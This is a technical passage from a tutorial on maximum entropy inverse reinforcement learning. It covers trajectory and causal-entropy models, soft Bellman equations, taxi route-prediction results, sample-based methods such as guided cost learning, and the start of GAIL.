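Under the trajectory model, the driver heads towards C two-thirds of the time only because the road splits beyond C. That seems reasonable if the two branches cross different parts of town, but much less so if they pass on either side of the same small square.

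Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *LESS is More*. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle by one path on the left or one on the right, and both are equally good. The model gives the left path a probability of one half. If we add two more paths on the right that are almost the same as the existing one, the probability of going left drops to one quarter, though the person's real options have hardly changed. The problem is hard to avoid for a robot arm or a walking person, because the possible trajectories form a continuum and some regions of it are more crowded than others.

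Their correction, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories exist:

$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')}.$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward and $s(\tau,\tau')$ is a similarity score that is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls as their features differ more. If the two routes via C on the map above are near-duplicates, LESS halves the weight of each, and the probabilities become 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The single-choice model gives the same probabilities, but LESS has a better basis for them because it uses the similarity of the routes rather than where they happen to fork. If the two routes via C have very different features, LESS again gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

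Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online, who chose among paths around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A separate group of 37 saw one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. For this second group, the uncorrected model predicted 23 per cent and LESS predicted 47.5. The result is inconsistent with the first prediction and consistent with the second, but with only 37 people it is also consistent with a fair range of other values. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

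The correction changes what a robot infers as well as what it predicts. The uncorrected model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, where many similar alternatives inflate the partition function, and too much from one in a sparse region. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences repeatedly, using different random samples of alternative trajectories. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more stable estimates than the uncorrected model from a single demonstration. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, LESS was less stable, and they don't know whether it was also less accurate. LESS also needs a list of features that captures what people regard as similar, and the modeller could get that list wrong.

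### Taxis in Pittsburgh

The main early test of the trajectory model used GPS data that Ziebart and colleagues collected from the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the traces to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, and split the record into about 13,000 trips. After discarding about 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end.

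| Model | Distance matched (%) | Trips at least 90% matched (%) | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38 | 43.12 | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29 | 46.56 | none |
| Single-choice, most likely route | 77.30 | 50.37 | −7.91 |
| Single-choice, lowest-cost route | 77.74 | 50.75 | none |
| Trajectory model | 78.79 | 52.98 | −6.85 |

The trajectory model was best on every measure, but it led the single-choice model by only 2.6 percentage points on trips matched. Searching for the lowest-cost route with the single-choice model's fitted weights removes label bias from the prediction step. The two single-choice rows show that this recovers only 0.4 points, so most of the gap must come from the weights themselves.

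The trajectory model's advantage looks clearer in the log probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 1.06 means that it assigned a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the single-choice model did. Some of this gap may arise because the trajectory model used a preselected set of reasonable routes, while the single-choice model also had to assign probability to unreasonable ones.

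In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues raised the share of matched trips to 61.0 per cent. They added time of day, accidents and congestion, gave each road segment its own feature, and trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20. The fastest-route rule matched 44.0 per cent there, almost the same as before, so the improvement probably doesn't come from easier trips.

They also predicted where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. For a driver who has gone from A to B, the posterior probability of a destination $g$ is proportional to

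$$P(g)\, \exp(R(\tau_{A \to B}))\, \frac{Z_{B \to g}}{Z_{A \to g}},$$

where $P(g)$ is the prior, $R(\tau_{A \to B})$ is the reward of the part already driven, which is the same for every destination and so cancels, and each $Z$ sums over all routes between the two points. If the driver has been heading west, the ratio is small for destinations in the east. With a fifth of the trip observed, the average error was 5.8 kilometres, against 7.3 for the best version of Predestination, an earlier system.

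The later work on Google Maps treats the competing models as settings of one method, which models the next $H$ choices as noisy and all later ones as perfect. With $H = 0$ this is maximum margin planning, with $H = 1$ it is the single-choice model, and with no limit on $H$ it is the trajectory model. On trips in a set of metropolitan areas, with the most flexible reward, the trajectory model predicted the exact route for 50.1 per cent of car journeys and the single-choice model for 49.9 per cent. For two-wheelers, the trajectory model scored 54.9 per cent and the single-choice model 55.5 per cent. Maximum margin planning was about three points behind in both cases. An intermediate setting of $H$ did best, at 50.3 per cent for cars and 55.6 per cent for two-wheelers. Label bias evidently reduces accuracy little on this task, so a modeller could reasonably choose between the trajectory and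 single-choice models by how much computation each needs.

*A Survey of Maximum Entropy-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the classical algorithm as limited to linear rewards and small, discrete environments with known transitions. The Google Maps model had a neural network in its reward and 200 million states, so the trajectory model itself does not require linear rewards or small environments. The road network was still discrete, with known transitions.

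### Trajectories of different lengths

Adding a constant to the reward of every step has no effect if all trajectories have the same length, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. But real trips vary in the number of road segments, so the constant makes the model favor longer or shorter routes, depending on its sign. Adding 0.5 per segment multiplies the probability of a 12-segment route relative to a 10-segment one by 2.7. The Pittsburgh model had a fitted penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which discouraged routes made of many short roads.

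According to Snoswell and colleagues, earlier algorithms for the trajectory model assumed demonstrations of equal length. Their algorithm sums over every length up to that of the longest demonstration, $L$. Computing this sum directly takes time proportional to $L^2$. They reduce this to $L$ by padding shorter trajectories with an artificial final state that has zero reward, which makes all trajectories the same length without changing their rewards. On a small grid problem, this made the computation about a hundred times faster. They also warn that a shortcut based on sampling trajectories may give short demonstrations too much weight.

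They derive the model differently too. Let $q(\tau)$ be the product of the starting and transition probabilities along a trajectory, leaving out the demonstrator's choices. Among all distributions that match the features, they choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$, and the answer is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}.$$

In a deterministic environment with one starting state, $q$ is the same for every possible trajectory, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising entropy. The resulting distribution is over trajectories of limited length, so the implied policy can depend on how many steps remain. For example, a driver might turn differently at the same junction early and late in a trip. Snoswell and colleagues, like most others, still use the fitted reward with policies that ignore the time step.

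They also prove that the published steps of the 2008 algorithm don't always compute the expected features correctly, and report that Ziebart confirmed this. They then fitted the 2008 algorithm and an exact version to taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments with deterministic transitions. The exact version predicted routes better than a shortest-distance rule. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights each matched only about a tenth as much distance as that rule.

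This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh result, where the trajectory model beat every rival. One likely reason is that the Pittsburgh experiment used a different calculation, which summed over preselected routes. Since the exact algorithm fits the same model and did best in Porto, the failure there is stronger evidence against the published pseudocode than against the model.

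## Allowing for chance in the environment

The trajectory model scores an agent's choices and luck together, such as a driver's decision to take the motorway and the traffic jam the driver happens to meet there. In the general form that Snoswell and colleagues derived, a trajectory's probability is proportional to $q(\tau)\exp(R(\tau))$, where $q(\tau)$ contains the transition probabilities. Including $q$ doesn't correct for chance, because the exponential still makes lucky trajectories more probable than they really are.

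### A gamble with a fair coin

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between a safe action that yields 1 point and a gamble that yields +3 or −3 points with equal chance, for an average of 0. The number of points is the only feature, and its weight is $\theta$. If $\theta = 1$ and the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, they choose the safe action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73 per cent, and average 0.73 points per choice.

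The trajectory model gives the safe action a weight of $e^{\theta}$, a winning gamble $\tfrac12 e^{3\theta}$ and a losing gamble $\tfrac12 e^{-3\theta}$. Fitting it means finding the $\theta$ that makes its average payoff equal to the demonstrator's:

$$\frac{e^{\theta} + \tfrac32 e^{3\theta} - \tfrac32 e^{-3\theta}}{e^{\theta} + \tfrac12 e^{3\theta} + \tfrac12 e^{-3\theta}} = 0.731.$$

The solution is $\theta \approx 0.05$, a twentieth of the true weight.

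| | Demonstrator | Fitted trajectory model | Fitted policy when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 73.1% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Gamble and win | 13.4% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Gamble and lose | 13.4% | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Average payoff | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The fitted model matches the demonstrations' average only because 57.5 per cent of gambles win in the model. A real coin wins less often, so the policy earns 0.51 when we run it and doesn't match the demonstrations' features.

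Choosing a different $\theta$ doesn't help much. The probability of the safe action peaks at 51.4 per cent, when $\theta = \ln 2/6 \approx 0.12$, and then falls. At the true weight of 1 it is only 21 per cent. A larger weight should describe a demonstrator who cares more about payoffs and so avoids the gamble, but above that peak it makes the predicted behaviour more likely to include the gamble.

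The fitted weight has the right sign, so a planner that maximised the fitted reward would always take the safe action. In this example, though, the weight is the wrong size, and the model mispredicts what the demonstrator will do. Giving each outcome its own feature would correct the predictions, because the model would then have to match wins and losses separately. But the fitted reward would rate winning and losing as equally good, so it would be a bad guide to any gamble with different odds.

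### Reinforcement learning as inference

The same optimism appears in reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the problem is to find a policy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how to turn planning into a probability problem. We give each time step a yes-or-no variable that marks it as optimal with probability $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$. This requires rewards of zero or less, which we can arrange by subtracting a constant. We then assume that every step was optimal and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent probably took. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the posterior distribution over trajectories is exactly the trajectory model.

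For the gamble at $\theta = 1$, subtracting 3 from every payoff gives −2 for the safe action, 0 for a win and −6 for a loss. The safe action is then "optimal" with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the gamble with probability 0.50, almost all of it from the wins. Given that the step was "optimal", the probability that the agent gambled is therefore 79 per cent. This inference is correct, but it doesn't tell a planner which action to choose, just as studying only rich people is a poor way to decide whether to buy lottery tickets.

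We can see the error in the recursion for action values. Conditioning on optimality gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')},$$

where the ordinary Bellman equation would have the plain average of $V(s')$. (As in Levine's derivation, there is no discounting here.) The log of an average of exponentials is never below the plain average, and when the next state's value varies only a little, the excess is about half its variance. So the trajectory model does little harm where chance barely affects the reward, and none on a road map with certain outcomes.

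When the stakes are large, this recursion gives bad outcomes too little weight. An outcome with probability $p$, however terrible, can lower the value by at most $-\log(1-p)$ compared with certainty of the better outcome. For the commuter who minds a minute as much as a dollar, a one-in-five chance of losing 20 minutes lowers the motorway's value only as much as a 13-second delay would. The motorway is therefore worth −14.2 under this recursion, when its true average is −18.

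Gleave and Toyer give a harsher example. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a certain two-step route, or try a shortcut that ends half the time in a state worth −100. If the shortcut's reward counts in full and the longer route's is multiplied by $\gamma$, the trajectory model favours the shortcut whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.31. Changing the −100 to minus a million would not noticeably change this threshold.

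Levine explains the optimism as an assumption that the agent partly controls the environment. The posterior changes the transition probabilities as well as the actions, with a penalty for moving those probabilities away from their true values. At $\theta = 1$, the gamble wins 99.8 per cent of the time under the posterior.

The repair is to take that control away. Instead of using the exact posterior, we look for the closest distribution to it, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among distributions that keep the true transitions:

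$$\hat p(\tau) = q(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is again the product of the true starting and transition probabilities, so only the policy $\pi$ is free. Approximating a posterior by the best member of a restricted family is called *variational inference*. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel, and minimising the divergence becomes the same as maximising

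$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

This is the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy's choices. The exact posterior isn't useful to an agent that can't influence the coin. The solution to this objective instead uses the plain average of the next state's value, so the gamble is again worth 0.

### Randomness in the choices alone

Eight years earlier, Ziebart and colleagues had reached the same form of policy by starting with demonstrations instead of a reward. Their 2010 method, *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, still chooses the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrated features, but it measures randomness differently.

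The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the policy's choices and one from the environment. In the gamble, the demonstrator's choice has 0.84 bits of entropy. The coin adds one bit whenever the demonstrator gambles, which averages 0.27 bits, so the total is 1.11 bits. If we maximise the total with no other constraint, the best policy gambles two times in three, because tossing the coin more often adds entropy.

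*Causal entropy* counts only the first part:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Causal entropy measures how unpredictable each action is, given what is known when the demonstrator takes it. Conditioning on the complete sequence of states would be a mistake, because that sequence includes what happened after the action. If we know that the payoff was +3, we know that the demonstrator gambled, so by that measure the choice has no randomness. With no constraint, causal entropy is highest when the two actions are equally likely.

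The method looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \tilde f,$$

with the action probabilities in each state adding to one and the transition probabilities fixed at their known values. Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's average discounted feature totals.

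### Deriving the soft Bellman equations

As before, we put a multiplier $\theta$ on the feature constraint. For a given $\theta$, the policy has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\right] - \theta \cdot \tilde f.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is a planning problem with reward $\theta \cdot \phi$ and a bonus for unpredictable choices, so we can solve it backwards from the final step.

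At the final step nothing follows, and in each state we choose probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(\theta \cdot \phi(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big)$. With a multiplier $\mu$ for the requirement that they add to one, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta \cdot \phi(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s) - 1 + \mu = 0.$$

The probability of an action is therefore proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(s,a))$. Substituting these probabilities into the total gives its maximum value, $\log \sum_a \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(s,a))$.

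One step earlier the problem has the same shape, except that each action also leads to a future whose best achievable total we have just computed. Repeating the argument gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

$Q$ and $V$ are *soft values*. The log-sum-exp replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation, and the last formula is the Boltzmann choice model applied to soft values. With a fixed number of steps, the values also depend on how many steps remain. With unlimited steps and a discount factor below 1, Gleave and Toyer note that repeating the update always converges to a single solution. Discounting therefore prevents the divergence that loops caused in the trajectory model.

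Let $Z_s = e^{V(s)}$ be the partition function at state $s$, and set $\gamma = 1$. With random transitions, the trajectory model averages $Z_{s'}$ over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm. The causal model differs only in taking the logarithm before averaging.

For the gamble, a policy's average payoff equals its probability of taking the safe action, so a policy must take the safe action 73 per cent of the time to match 0.73. The causal model does so and returns $\theta = 1$. Ziebart and colleagues also extend the worst-case guarantee for log loss to this setting, where the forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far. For the gamble, the causal model's expected loss is 0.84 bits per choice and the fitted trajectory model's is 0.99.

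### Finding the weights

The gradient has a familiar form. The log-likelihood of the observed choices, with later choices discounted, is the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)$. Each $Q$ contains the discounted average of the next state's $V$, which cancels against the $-V$ one step later if the transitions in the data follow the known probabilities. What remains is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - V(s_0),$$

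plus a constant, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives $\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\nabla Q(s,a)$, and applying this step after step adds up the features along the policy's path:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

So maximum likelihood and feature matching agree again, and because $V(s_0)$ is convex in the weights, any local maximum is a global one. When $\gamma$ is below 1, this is not an ordinary likelihood, since it gives later choices less weight. The backward and forward passes work as they did for the trajectory model, with the backward pass using the soft Bellman equations. Gleave and Toyer add that the likelihood version also works with a nonlinear reward, although the feature-matching justification no longer applies.

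The condition about transitions in the data matters more than it seems. Suppose we record 100 choices, 73 safe and 27 gambles, and the demonstrator happens to win 17 of the gambles. Luck at least that good happens about one time in eight. The recorded average payoff is 0.94, and a policy can match it only by taking the safe action 94 per cent of the time, which requires $\theta \approx 2.8$. Maximum likelihood on the choices gives $\theta = \ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$. With 20 wins, the recorded average would be 1.12, which is higher than any policy's expected payoff. The solution, which Ziebart and colleagues mention in passing, is to compute the demonstrator's average features from the observed choices and the known transition probabilities, ignoring how the coin landed.

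Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They produced five demonstrations of imperfect hovering by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, a setup that favors a model of noisy optimality. Maximum margin planning did badly, because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. An ordinary optimal controller using the causal model's fitted cost hovered better than the demonstrator. They show that, for quadratic costs like these, such a controller never does worse than the demonstrator on the true cost.

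### When every outcome is certain

If each action has one certain outcome and $\gamma = 1$, the soft Bellman equation becomes $Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\left(\sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)\right) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\exp(V(s_0))}.$$

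This is the trajectory model, with $Z = \exp(V(s_0))$. On the small map with three routes from A to B, each with a reward of −2, the soft value at A is $\log(3e^{-2}) \approx -0.90$. This is $\log 3$ higher than the reward of any single route because there are three routes.

The causal model therefore inherits the trouble with near-duplicate routes. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address it by giving each state its own scale $\mu(s)$ for randomness:

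$$V(s) = \mu(s)\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\mu(s)}\right), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\mu(s)}\right).$$

If the two roads out of junction C are nearly identical, a scale near zero at C removes the bonus for having both, and the three routes get probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The modeller can learn the scales along with the reward, using features such as how much the routes through a state overlap. In tests on taxi trips and a grid world, the extended model recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard one. LESS is a different remedy, which needs a measure of similarity between whole trajectories.

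### The same equations from hidden reasons

Economists had these equations more than twenty years before Ziebart and colleagues, and derived them by assuming that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. A labour economist, for example, might use their *dynamic discrete choice* models to infer what workers value from their choices between job offers. Rawat and Rust trace the version used here to Rust's 1987 work, which extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices.

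In this model an action's reward has two parts, $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The demonstrator sees both and takes the best action. The observer sees only the state, so the *shock* $\varepsilon(a)$, perhaps a traffic report or a wish to pass the bakery, makes the choices look random. The standard assumption is that shocks are drawn independently for each action and step from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, which has a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

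Gumbel shocks make the algebra unusually easy. With a scale of 1, the probability that a shock is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x+c)})$, where $c \approx 0.577$ sets the mean to zero. The best total on offer is below $x$ only if every action's total is, so we multiply:

$$P\left(\max_a\,[Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)] \le x\right) = \prod_a \exp\left(-e^{-(x - Q(s,a) + c)}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x - V(s) + c)}\right),$$

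with $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. The best total is itself a Gumbel variable, and its mean is $V(s)$, the soft value. A similar calculation gives the probability that action $a$ comes out best, which is $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. Before the next shocks arrive, the demonstrator expects the next state to be worth $V(s')$, so $Q$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation too.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states that giving entropy a weight of 1 is equivalent to assuming mean-zero Gumbel shocks. More generally, the weight on entropy corresponds to the scale of the shocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum causal entropy and several of the economists' estimators, including two-step ones that estimate the policy first, have objectives, policies and gradients of the same form.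 The methods differ in how they approximate the soft values, which affects speed.

### What the randomness means

The two derivations give the same probabilities for every choice, so choice data cannot distinguish them. They differ in what the demonstrator gains from choosing. In the gamble, the soft value is $\log(e + 1) \approx 1.31$, while the average payoff is only 0.73. The 0.58 difference is a reward for being unpredictable in the entropy version, and the average shock the demonstrator gains by choosing well in the economists' version. A demonstrator who takes the safe action has an average shock of 0.31, and one who gambles has an average shock of 1.31, because the gamble is worthwhile only when the demonstrator has a good private reason to take it.

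Rawat and Rust plainly prefer the second reading, and say it isn't clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention work by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of finding out about the options, but that result covers a single decision, and they think extending it to sequences would require a more elaborate model. The choice of reading may not matter for a robot that has to reproduce behaviour, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the demonstrator. Suppose we remove the gamble, so that the demonstrator always gets 1. The demonstrator then loses 0.31 per choice if the randomness came from private reasons, but gains 0.27 if it came from mistakes.

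Gleave and Toyer do describe the randomness as mistakes, but the equations fit that description badly. The earlier driver, with $\beta = 0.2$ per minute, chooses between a road that always takes 11 minutes and a second road that takes 10 minutes, or 20 after a wrong turn at a junction. The second road averages 11.2 minutes when wrong turns are included. Its soft value is equivalent to 9.4 minutes, less than the 10 minutes a perfect driver would take, because soft values include a bonus for having a choice at the junction.

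| How the model values the junction | Probability of taking the second road |
|---|---|
| Average result, including missed turns | 49% |
| Perfect choice at the junction | 55% |
| Soft value | 58% |

A driver who knows about the missed turns should avoid the junction, and a driver who will get fresh information there should be drawn to it. Soft values suit the second driver, but they make the prediction for the first less accurate, even though they remove the single-choice model's inconsistency between present and later choices. Unlike the choice between shocks and a taste for unpredictability, this difference affects behaviour, so a modeller with enough data on both roads could test it.

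The shock version's own weak point is its assumption that the draws are independent. Rawat and Rust call both this assumption and the Gumbel shape restrictive, and say that economists adopt them largely to keep the computation manageable. Private reasons often last from one choice to the next. If a burst water main keeps a driver off the main road for a week, the model treats the five mornings as independent bad draws for that road and attributes much of the avoidance to a lasting dislike of it.

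## Matching behaviour when states cannot be enumerated

Each method so far adjusts the reward many times, and before each adjustment it computes the behaviour that the current reward implies. This requires the partition function in the trajectory model and soft values in the causal model, and both calculations go through every state. Rawat and Rust put one pass through the Bellman equation at roughly $|A||S|^2$ operations, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, which is impractical for many robots. In one of the experiments below, a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a hole has a state of 26 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. With only ten grid points for each number, there would be $10^{26}$ states. The calculations also require exact transition probabilities, which nobody has for a peg scraping the edge of a hole.

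The alternative is to run a policy, record what happens and use the recorded trajectories as a sample of everything that could have happened.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a *baseline policy*, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. Let $Q(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ when the baseline runs in the real environment. Among all distributions whose average feature totals lie within a small tolerance of the demonstrator's, they choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$. (Relative entropy is another name for this divergence.) The same Lagrangian argument as before gives

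$$P(\tau) = \frac{Q(\tau)\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Snoswell and colleagues point out that this is the trajectory model with a different reference distribution. If all trajectories have the same length and the baseline is uniform, the two models are identical.

The gradient still requires the model's average features. *Importance sampling* estimates them from trajectories that some other policy produced, by giving each trajectory a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities, so these cancel. For $N$ sampled trajectories, the estimate is

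$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j f_{\tau_j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{U(\tau_j)}{\pi(\tau_j)}\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\tau_j}),$$

where $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the products of the action probabilities under the baseline and under the sampling policy. A robot can therefore learn a reward by trying things out, without a model of its environment.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid where moves fail 30 per cent of the time. With ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories, it found a reward similar to the true one. A version of the trajectory model that first estimated the transition probabilities from samples missed the reward at the goal.

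Even with the cancellation, the method can overestimate the probability of lucky outcomes, as the trajectory model does. Boularias and colleagues state that the return of the policy extracted from $P$ differs from the demonstrator's by no more than the tolerances allow. The earlier gamble with a fair coin is a counterexample. With a uniform baseline, a tolerance of zero and unlimited samples, the method learns the same weight as the trajectory model, and its policy's return falls short of the demonstrator's by the same amount.

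Poor samples cause a separate problem. Suppose one random trajectory in 1,000 completes a task, success is the only feature and its true weight is 10. The model then succeeds 96 per cent of the time, because it counts each success $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as heavily as a failure. If the demonstrator also succeeds 96 per cent of the time, the gradient should be zero. But about nine in ten batches of 100 random trajectories contain no success. With such a batch, the model's estimated success rate is zero, so the algorithm raises a weight that was already correct. Changing the weight cannot add a success to the batch, so the estimate stays at zero and the algorithm raises the weight again on every later pass.

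### Improving the sampler alongside the reward

An ideal sampler would produce each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. Every importance weight would then be equal, and a single trajectory would be enough to compute the partition function, but finding such a sampler amounts to solving the planning problem.

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) alternates between updating the reward, which is a neural network, and gradually improving the policy. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy a few times (five in the simulations), adds the trajectories to a pool, and uses the whole pool to update the reward. It then improves the policy under the new reward. This policy step maximises reward plus entropy, relies on a local linear model of the environment fitted to recent trajectories, and limits how much the policy can change in one round. Because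 the pool comes from many past policies, the algorithm weights each trajectory using its average probability under all of them.

At first, the objective often grew without bound when batches were small. The network could raise the reward near the demonstrations without raising the estimated partition function, because no sampled trajectory went there. Finn and colleagues fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. The demonstrations then need weights too, which depend on how likely the demonstrator was to produce them. That probability is unknown, so the method estimates it by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

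Some earlier methods dropped the importance weights. Finn and colleagues tested the effect of this by generating demonstrations from a known distribution, for a point moving towards a target. The behaviour learned without the weights had about the right average but varied too much, while the behaviour learned without the entropy term in the policy step didn't vary at all.

A related mistake still appears in newer work. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) study agents that have to infer a goal from a single demonstration. Each goal has its own partition function, which reflects how much reward trajectories generally collect for that goal, so a demonstration that does well on an easy goal is weak evidence for it. They prove that one existing method, which matches the demonstrator's state visits and ignores the partition function,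 systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy. Their own method trains a network to infer goals from trajectories, which avoids computing the partition function directly.

Finn and colleagues also tried guided cost learning on a real robot. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. One task was to place a dish gently in a rack. A hand-written reward for this task had produced a movement that cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to find with a camera, and the score was the share of almonds that ended up in the cup.

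| Task | Relative entropy method | Policy from guided cost learning | New policy trained on its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Finn and colleagues' method did much better than relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, probably because it samples adaptively. In the simulations, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. The last column shows the results with the almond cup in a new position. The robot did well if it went on learning the reward and the policy together there, but badly if it trained a new policy on the reward it already had. Finn and colleagues say that the learned reward often explains the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

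### From rewards to visits

If only the policy will be used, it may not be necessary to learn a reward first. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy results from running reinforcement learning on an inferred reward, so that they could search for that policy directly.

Their argument uses the occupancy measure, which counts discounted visits to each state-action pair:

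$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The expected return of a policy is then $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. Each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, because dividing the visits to a state-action pair by all visits to its state gives the probability of that action. So we can search over occupancy measures instead of policies.

Now let the reward take any value at any pair, and add a *regulariser* $\psi(r)$, a penalty that discourages some rewards more than others. (Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning becomes

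$$\max_r \min_\pi \left[\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) - H(\pi) - \psi(r)\right],$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The reward tries to put the demonstrator ahead of the policy, and the policy tries to catch up. For a convex $\psi$, the expression is concave in the reward and convex in the visits, so we can swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The reward then appears only in the inner problem,

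$$\psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) = \max_r \left[\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) - \psi(r)\right],$$

and the policy solves

$$\min_\pi \; \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) - H(\pi).$$

This problem involves only visits, and the penalty on rewards has become a measure of the distance between the demonstrator's visits and the policy's.

| Rewards allowed or penalised | Distance that the policy minimises |
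|---|---|
| Any reward, no penalty | Infinite unless all visits match exactly |
| Weighted sums of features, weight vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between feature expectations |
| Any reward, penalty of half the sum of squares | Half the sum of squared differences in visits |

Exact matching, in the first row, is impractical with a finite record. Most state-action pairs in a large environment have no recorded visits, so exact matching would forbid nearly everything the demonstrator didn't do. Abbeel and Ng's criterion, in the second row, can be used in large environments, but it can fail badly if no weighted sum of the features explains the behaviour. On a simulated four-legged "ant", two methods whose rewards were weighted sums of features learned policies that did worse than random actions.

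### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon chose a regulariser that allows very flexible rewards and adapts to the demonstrations. The resulting method, GAIL, trains a classifier $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy and not from the demonstrator. The policy and the classifier work against each other:

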